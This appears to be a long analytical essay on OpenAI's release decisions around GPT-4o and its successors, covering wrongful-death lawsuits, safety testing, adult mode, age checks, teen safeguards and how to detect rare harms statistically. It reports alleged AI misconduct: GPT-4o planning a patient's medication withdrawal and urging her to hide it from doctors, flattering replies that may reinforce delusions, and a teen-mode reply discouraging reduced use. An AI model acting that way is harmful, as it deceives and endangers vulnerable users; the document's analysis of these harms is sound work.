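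Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, according to *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026). They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that an OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer in use. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died.

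The Times's count has the same problem, because HH was available for only about five days. If 50 crises had begun at an even rate from March to August, a period of 184 days, one or two would have begun while HH was in use:

$$50 \times \frac{5}{184} \approx 1.4$$

The true number could be higher, since HH was the most flattering version, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 50.

Even a crisis that began during those five days might have had another cause. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, although a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could plausibly make it worse. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5 to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

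However, the dates do not clear OpenAI. Brooks's conversations took place after Altman had publicly called recent versions too flattering and the company had restored one of them. The choice of GG is therefore more relevant to his case than the launch of HH. The Raine case depends on even earlier decisions, which the family traces back to the first release of GPT-4o.

### The dispute over testing in May 2024

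Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raines, told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The family expects to show that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading safety researcher, quit over it, according to a statement from the plaintiffs' side, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Florida, which sued in June 2026, alleges that OpenAI cut its safety evaluation to one week to beat a Google launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

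The claim about the single week comes from a 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

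OpenAI did not deny the timetable. A member of the testing team, speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

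The fallback is the best part of OpenAI's defence, because it meant the test results could affect which version the public received. On paper, the tests could also block a release, since the rule OpenAI printed with GPT-4o's system card allowed it to deploy only models whose risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards. But the fallback protected the launch date as well as the public, and OpenAI did not publish the card until August, almost three months after the launch. The group of advisers who reviewed the results had been told to expect little time.

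The evidence about Sutskever is weaker. He had at first supported the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and had been absent from OpenAI since Altman's return that month. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after the launch, which fits the family's claim but also fits a departure that had been coming for months. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned within days and was more explicit, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

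Longer testing might not have helped Adam Raine. The disputed protocol tested for catastrophic risks, such as whether GPT-4o could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. A second week of the same tests would not have shown how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager over several months.

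## GPT-5, the return of GPT-4o and the shelved adult mode

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the less flattering GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within a week. Their attachment to the old model gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep offering it, and later a reason to make its successors warmer.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and several other models without a notice period, and old conversations opened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. According to Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, one aim was to remove a confusing menu of models. Safety does not seem to have been the reason, although OpenAI had admitted the week before that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

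Some people who complained on Reddit had lost a tool that suited their work, while others had used GPT-4o for role play or comfort. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman wrote that this attachment felt "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

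On 8 August Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August it was back for everyone on a paid plan, from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $200. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He said GPT-5 would become warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

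Free users who had grown attached to GPT-4o could therefore get it back only by paying. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to subscribers leaving. Cancellations are persuasive because a company sees the loss quickly. A hypothetical company with 10 million subscribers at $20 a month would lose $4 million a month if 2% of them cancelled over a change of model, and it would know within days. If keeping the old model harmed some users, the company might not find out until much later, perhaps from a lawsuit. The Raines sued OpenAI two weeks after GPT-4o came back.

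OpenAI had a decent argument for restoring GPT-4o, because suddenly losing a chatbot can hurt people who depend on it. Platformer recommended that developers give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. But that argument supports setting a fixed end date, and OpenAI made the model's future depend on how much people used it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, which is not clearly "plenty". The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not specify which users it was counting. If it meant the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in autumn 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, though free users couldn't choose the model at all. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April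 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still use it in their own products.

OpenAI also wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

### Grief after a change of personality

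Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Daniel De Freitas who built Meena) studied how users react to such changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the study, which covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both the switch to GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to the companion app Replika. The Replika update removed erotic role play after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy also lost the feature, and some took the loss as a romantic rejection.

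Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts that expressed sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts about loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

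The rise in negative posts on the ChatGPT forum overstates users' grief, since many people were angry about disrupted work routines. The mental health figures are based on words in posts, not clinical assessments. De Freitas acknowledged that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users and may have fewer friends offline. He predicted that the average person would still react, but less strongly.

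De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can give people a sense of security and isn't a problem in itself, but he worries that it leaves them vulnerable to whatever the company does next. Developers therefore can't rely on a rollback as much as they might expect. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update after five days without causing much grief, but GPT-4o had been in use for over a year by the time OpenAI withdrew it. Withdrawing a warm model hurts people more the longer it has been in use, so testing for emotional reliance is most useful before launch.

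### OpenAI's estimates of users at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post of 27 October, gave estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble. The numbers of people in the table assume 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
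| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. OpenAI used "heightened attachment" to mean signs that someone was attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, so merely enjoying a chat did not count.

To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation and asked outside clinicians to review them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations from after the release of GPT-5. The sample must therefore date from between 7 August and 27 October, but OpenAI did not give the exact dates or the sample's size. Because the team analysed only conversations from after the switch, the estimates cannot show whether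 such conversations had been more common under GPT-4o.

The rarity of these conversations makes the estimates fragile. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Let $r$ be the true share of users in trouble, $s$ the share of them that the system detects, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then

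$$\text{share flagged} = r s + (1 - r) f$$

If the true share were 0.05%, and the system detected 80% of those users and wrongly flagged 0.03% of the rest, it would flag 0.07% of users, and over 40% of those flags would be false alarms. The system would also flag 0.07% if the true share were 0.14% and it missed half of those users but flagged no one wrongly. OpenAI did not publish its error rates or mention correcting the estimates for them, and it warned that the numbers "may change materially".

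These figures are also weekly. The share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year is presumably somewhere between 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if different people did each week. None of the figures show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

### The tests that entered the launch process

As of May 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not been part of its launch process. In the October post, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as delusions and mania, to its standard pre-release safety tests.

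OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the first results. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians, and it ran the new tests on both the updated version and the one from August. A language model graded whether each response broke OpenAI's policies. The share of cases passed rose from 50.7% in the August version to 97.6% in the October version for emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health. Neither test existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model whose handling of emotional reliance it had not yet measured in this way.

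The tests probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built both around cases that its existing models handled badly, and almost any different model would do better on those. If two equally good models each failed 10% of prompts at random, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second about 90%.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. They judged 507 responses to difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On the automated test, the new model failed in 2.4% of cases, compared with 49.3% for the August GPT-5, a drop of 95%. OpenAI had already described the August model as an improvement on GPT-4o, so the drop should have been larger against GPT-4o. The automated grader was therefore probably more lenient than the clinicians,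 although the two sets of conversations differed. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

The October version also did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. Its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

Independent testers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, where emotional reliance would show.

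OpenAI confirmed in its system card for GPT-5.1 that later models went through the new tests. The instant version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on mental health than the October GPT-5, though better than the August one. OpenAI still released it, so a slight decline is evidently not enough to block a launch. Neither the October post nor the addendum gives a score that would block one, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI uses these tests to block releases or only records the results.

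The tests have become more realistic. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI was using very long conversations seeded with bad replies from older models and checking the results against measurements from live use. In May 2026, OpenAI described tests of GPT-5.5 Instant in which a simulated user has an extended conversation with the model. Scores may have levelled off, though. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in that generation on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm.

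### Code Orange

In the same month that OpenAI published its estimates, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four of them described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of 2025.

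OpenAI does not seem to have wanted people to become dependent, since strongly attached users are far too few to meet a goal of 5% more daily users. If 800 million people each use ChatGPT three days a week, it averages about 343 million daily users, and a 5% increase means 17 million more. If all of the 1.2 million people with heightened attachment went from three days a week to seven, the daily average would rise by about 700,000, or 0.2%.

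The pressure comes instead from qualities that please many people slightly. If a warmer tone leads the average user to open ChatGPT on one extra day every six or seven weeks, OpenAI meets its target. The same warmth may deepen the attachment of the 0.15%, but that will not lower the count of daily users and could even raise it very slightly.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and looked at whether people returned because that showed ChatGPT was useful. Return visits often do show this, but they look the same in the data whether the user came to practise Spanish or to avoid calling a friend. A company with a growth target therefore needs a separate measure to tell these cases apart. OpenAI had just built one, but it has not explained what would happen if the two measures conflicted.

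### Adult mode, announced and delayed

In mid-October 2025, Altman responded to people who found GPT-5 cold, writing that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. He said ChatGPT could act like a friend again, and that from December adults who had verified their age would be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI published its own figures on psychosis, suicide and attachment about two weeks later.

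OpenAI had debated erotic content before. In early 2021, executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on an OpenAI model, was sexual. The game sometimes introduced sexual violence that the player had not asked for. OpenAI cut off the game and banned erotic content later that year. Some employees proposed pornographic products in 2024, but others replied that OpenAI was already struggling with users' mental health, and the proposals came to nothing.

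This history comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story based on documents and unnamed sources. The new plan was narrower than the 2024 proposals, as ChatGPT would write erotic text but not produce erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman called the planned content smut rather than pornography, and said OpenAI trained its models to remind users that they needed real-world relationships. OpenAI also planned to monitor the long-term effects, good and bad.

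OpenAI staff had listed the risks of adult mode in internal documents, including compulsive use, emotional reliance, a drift towards more extreme material, and the crowding out of offline relationships. In January 2026, the company told its council of outside well-being advisers that it was going ahead despite their earlier reservations. The members were furious and unanimously opposed the plan, according to people familiar with the meeting. One of them, with suicides among ChatGPT users in mind, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Members also warned that users might become dependent and that minors would find a way to get access.

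The council could advise but not block. In its GPT-4o announcement at the end of that month, OpenAI said it was still making progress towards a ChatGPT for adults. It had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again, saying it was prioritising other products. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

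### The age check

Adult mode depended on keeping minors out. OpenAI's main tool for this was age prediction, a machine-learning model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, the account's age, when the user is active and what they talk about. OpenAI introduced it in most markets by January 2026. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age with an outside identity service.

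The people who spoke to the Journal said that the system had at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. They put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the rate held for all of them,

$$0.12 \times 100 \text{ million} = 12 \text{ million}$$

minors would have had access to adult mode. This is not a forecast. The system may have improved since, and many of those minors would not have looked for erotic chats. The rate might also be lower for teenagers who give their real age. The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10%, whereas The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also gave 12%. With 10%, the answer is 10 million, which would hardly have reassured the advisers.

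The Next Web took its figure to mean that one user in ten could be misclassified. The Journal's 12% is something different, the share of minors who pass as adults. A separate error rate applies to adults who are taken for minors, and a developer can usually lower one only by raising the other. In this example, 800 million users include 100 million minors, and every percentage except the 12% is invented:

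| Setting | Minors classed as adults | Minors admitted | Adults classed as minors | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported error rate | 12% | 12 million | 5% | 35 million |
| Stricter | 3% | 3 million | 15% | 105 million |

The first setting would give access to 665 million adults and 12 million minors. More than 98% of the people admitted would be adults, but 12 million is still a large number of minors. The stricter setting would keep out nine million more minors but require another 70 million adults to prove their age, and some of them would rather leave than upload an identity document to read erotica. A company trying to increase its daily users therefore has a reason to prefer the first setting.

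An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company's age prediction performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. Common Sense Media later tested it for *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment from October 2026. Testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and homework, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, and once stated it correctly, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

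Several accounts are too few to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on users' habits. But a user who says she is 13 is about the easiest case to classify. If adult mode had launched with the same system, ChatGPT could apparently have recognized from the conversation that a user was a child while the system still classed her account as an adult's.

### Why OpenAI stopped

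Published accounts give several reasons for the hold. The risk of emotional reliance was known from the start, and the advisers' unanimous objection in January did not stop the project. By March, other problems had emerged. Engineers struggled to make models trained to avoid sexual content produce it reliably, and training on sexual material also led to scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. The age check was letting too many minors through. Some employees asked what erotica had to do with the company's mission.

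Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. The Next Web thought this might have been the decisive objection. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and had just told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business. In the same week, it closed its video app, Sora, as part of a shift towards business products. Thubron reported in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI called such projects "side quests".

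The order of events suggests that financial concerns did more than the advisers' warnings to stop adult mode. By the calculation used for the launches of 2022 and 2023, a developer that expects a small gain and a large possible loss will wait, even if it gives no weight to harm to users. Altman had earlier suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. Once investors doubted that, the company had little to lose by holding back. The warnings may still have mattered indirectly, since a phrase like "sexy suicide coach" makes investors worry about reputation, and the lawsuits had made harm to users costly for the company.

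Employees may have found it uncomfortable to oppose adult mode. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, opposed it, and OpenAI later fired her. Thubron reported that the company said the dismissal was related to an allegation of sex discrimination, which Beiermeister denies, and not to her views on adult mode.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that before reconsidering adult mode, it would do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. This is a good condition, but OpenAI did not say how long the research would take or what result would lead to a launch. According to The Decoder, staff had also discussed scrapping the project.

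There is a serious case for letting adults choose. OpenAI officials told the Journal they were uncomfortable banning sexual content for adults. Some staff pointed out that people had once used similar reasoning to suppress other then-taboo subjects, such as gay and lesbian life. Erotic fiction is an old and mostly harmless genre, and adults can already get it from xAI's Grok. By refusing to write it, OpenAI may only send its customers to a company with weaker safeguards.

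This argument works well against the objection that erotica is unseemly, but less well against the objections about children's access and emotional reliance. Adults' freedom to read what they like does not justify a system that admits millions of children. Strict identity checks would deal with that problem but reduce adults' privacy. Emotional reliance would remain a problem even with perfect age checks, because some of the users OpenAI had counted as heavily attached were adults. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to users, remember their names and offer to continue the story late at night.

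Replika also shows that adults can't know in advance what they are agreeing to. Its subscribers freely chose an erotic companion, and the company then removed the erotic features overnight. If OpenAI released adult mode and a regulator or lawsuit later forced it to stop, far more people could face the same loss. A small trial with identity checks and a published end date would respect adult choice better than a general launch or an indefinite hold, and would produce the research that OpenAI says it needs.

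### ChatGPT for Teens

While the adult version stayed on hold, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It consists of settings and filters that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised fewer friend-like replies, alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, and a Study mode that gives hints instead of answers. Common Sense Media supported the idea of a separate version for teenagers at the time, but had not yet been able to test the product.

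When it did, it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers had sent about 2,000 prompts from teenage accounts before the launch and a similar number afterwards. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of those replies before the launch and in 23% after it. The share of replies that offered any resource fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that told the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

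On 201 prompts, a fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not be the cause. The reviewers also found much of the advice clinically sound, and sometimes better than before. For instance, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum calorie count and turned down every explicit request for sexual role play.

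The most disputed result concerns the alerts. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that the two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and told Marketplace in November that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. OpenAI's objection weakens the result for the other accounts, though a parent who links an account because she is worried that night would still want to know about the delay. The objection doesn't affect the findings on hotlines, friendliness or age prediction.

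Tom Siegel, who runs the institute behind the assessment, told IPM that the product "was rushed to market" (*ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*, 2026). He can judge how well the product works, but he did not see how OpenAI decided to launch it. The OpenAI Foundation pays for part of the institute's work, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, so it is hard to dismiss the institute as hostile to the company.

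The results on emotional reliance were the least encouraging. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, and the replies after the launch were mostly the same as before it, sometimes almost word for word. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned that sleep was important. ChatGPT reliably suggested telling an adult when another person posed the risk, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT.

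This need not contradict GPT-5's 97.6% score on OpenAI's own reliance test in 2025. That test used an older model and checked for replies that broke the company's policies in extreme conversations. A lonely 14-year-old may get hundreds of friendly replies to mildly worrying remarks, and every one of them can pass such a test.

OpenAI had promised reminders to take a break, but in nearly 2,000 prompts the testers saw only two, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three hours of use spread over several chats. On the day the assessment appeared, OpenAI announced that less than 2% of teenage users had spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, which could still be close to two million people if it had 100 million teenage users.

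OpenAI also kept asking for user feedback while the testers acted out crises. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT invited the user to rate it on the App Store. In another conversation, a tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT showed her two versions of a reply and asked her to choose the one she preferred.

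## Staged and withheld releases under written rules

OpenAI put adult mode on hold without saying what result would allow it to launch. In 2019 the company had tried a more gradual method with GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. The large developers have since written rules for when they may release a powerful model, and OpenAI applied its rules to two versions of its Astra model in 2026.

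### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a fluent news story about events that never happened. OpenAI feared that people would use it to fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, so at first it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

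Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between GPT-2 releases gave people time to study each version before the next came out. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but few seemed able to carry it out. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles, and in one group 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

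The Cornell result nearly confirmed OpenAI's original fear, but OpenAI continued the releases. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a competent propagandist would not discuss the work on a public forum.

Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could now download that copy while OpenAI still withheld the original. The delay still led to several useful studies, and it did OpenAI little harm because the company had no product to sell.

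### Between closed and open

Irene Solaiman, who had moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, later described a wider range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She distinguished six. The last column of the table adds a question that matters for rollbacks:

| Option | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | There is nothing to take back |
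| Gradual or staged | More over time | It depends on what each stage gives out |
| Hosted | A website or app that the developer runs | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other companies' software | Yes, but their products may break |
| Downloadable | The model itself | No |
| Fully open | The model, its code and its training data | No |

Solaiman argued that every release option has drawbacks. Closed systems are easier to control, but outsiders cannot check them, and they concentrate power in a few companies. Open systems allow more research but also more misuse.

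OpenAI could undo the flattering update to ChatGPT in a day because it runs the model on its own computers, whereas it could not have recalled any version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. But hosting a model does little to limit over-trust. The driver who missed her appeal deadline would have been just as wrong whether the chatbot's model was secret or public. To limit over-trust, a developer has to restrict who talks to the system, about what and for how long, as Google did with AI Test Kitchen's three narrow demos.

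### What a stage needs

A stage is useful only if its results can change what happens next. Suppose a developer has given its chatbot a warmer personality and wants to try it on some users first. It could write down a plan like this (the details are invented):

| Question | Plan |
|---|---|
| Who is admitted? | Adults who agreed to take part, assigned at random to the old or the new version |
| What is measured? | How often they accept planted errors, and how many show signs of emotional reliance |
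| What permits the next step? | The results rule out a rise above a limit fixed in advance |
| Who can stop it? | A named safety manager, whose decision the product team can't reverse |
| How fast is a rollback? | One hour, with the old version kept running throughout |

Random assignment lets the developer see what the new version changed even when the testers are volunteers, as they would be in the alpha phase that OpenAI promised in 2025.

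OpenAI did well on the second question with GPT-2, since outside researchers studied its persuasiveness and misuse. But OpenAI did not publish what result would have stopped the next release, and it could not withdraw the model once released.

The third question is the easiest to get wrong. A developer might decide to proceed unless the test finds a statistically significant rise in harm. This rule gives the developer a reason to run a small test, because a test with few users will rarely find a significant rise even if harm has increased.

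### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week gives a realistic starting point. If a new version raised the share to 0.10%, that would mean 240,000 more people a week among 800 million users. To find out beforehand, the developer gives the old version to one group and the new version to another. The number of users needed in each group is about

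$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.0007 and $p_2$ is 0.0010. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 148,000 users in each group. Smaller tests do much worse:

| Users in each group | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version | Chance of detecting the rise |
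|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 10 | 11% |
| 50,000 | 35 | 50 | 37% |
| 148,000 | 104 | 148 | 80% |

With 10,000 users in each group, there is a 27% chance that the worse version will produce no more cases than the old one. Even if the test finds 7 cases with the old version and 10 with the worse one, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of 0.05 percentage points to a rise of 0.11. A developer that required the results to rule out a rise of 0.03 points would see that this test was too small.

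These numbers hold only if the developer can identify every case correctly. If its classifier also wrongly flagged 0.03% of users in both groups, the developer would need about 200,000 users in each.

Two groups of 148,000 would together be less than 0.04% of OpenAI's weekly users, so OpenAI has enough users to run the test. A start-up with 50,000 customers doesn't, and would have to rely on simulated conversations or on any evidence that larger companies published.

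### Why slow harms escape a large test

A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't give a harm more time to develop. Suppose a new version makes no difference for two months, and then an extra 0.03% of users show signs of trouble each week. A two-week test with 10 million people in each group would find about 7,000 cases a week in both. The developer would estimate, precisely and correctly, that the new version did no harm in those two weeks, but the test would end before the harm began.

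The usual remedy is a holdback group, some users who stay on the old version long after everyone else has moved. In this example, 148,000 people in the holdback group and the same number on the new version would be enough to detect the difference from the third month onwards. The developer has to count people in the group it first assigned them to, even if they stop using the product, because those who were harmed may be the ones who leave.

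Frequent updates make it difficult to trace slow-developing harm to one version. OpenAI was changing GPT-4o's personality about every ten weeks, so someone who became dependent over six months would have talked to three or four versions. A holdback group that skipped all of these updates could show that together they had done harm, but not which one was responsible. Holding users back also raises an ethical problem if the new version is safer in other ways, since the developer would knowingly be keeping them on a worse model. Getting their consent and setting a fixed end date would reduce this problem.

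### What the companies' rules cover

Several developers have published policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what they share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some internal and external oversight. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can be compared on the points that matter most for over-trust:

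| Company and version | Is over-trust, persuasion or emotional reliance a blocking category? | May a rival's release relax the rules? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | Yes, under stated conditions | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Yes, the pledge to pause now depends on Anthropic's lead | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
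| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Only manipulation that could cause severe harm on a large scale | Possibly, as its commitments may depend on what others adopt | Review bodies inside Google |

OpenAI used to give persuasion more weight. In December 2023 it listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. GPT-4o scored highest on persuasion, where its text just reached "medium". OpenAI could not release a model rated above that level, so in principle the rule could have blocked a more persuasive model.

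In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported mixed expert reactions to the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others, including Steven Adler, expressing concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong accepted several of the changes but was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion.

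OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Leaving out persuasion is reasonable, because a persuasive chatbot doesn't obviously meet those tests and a framework that covered every harm would be less useful against the worst ones. But the same criteria exclude emotional reliance almost by definition, because it develops slowly and rarely kills, so OpenAI needs another rule that can block a launch over it.

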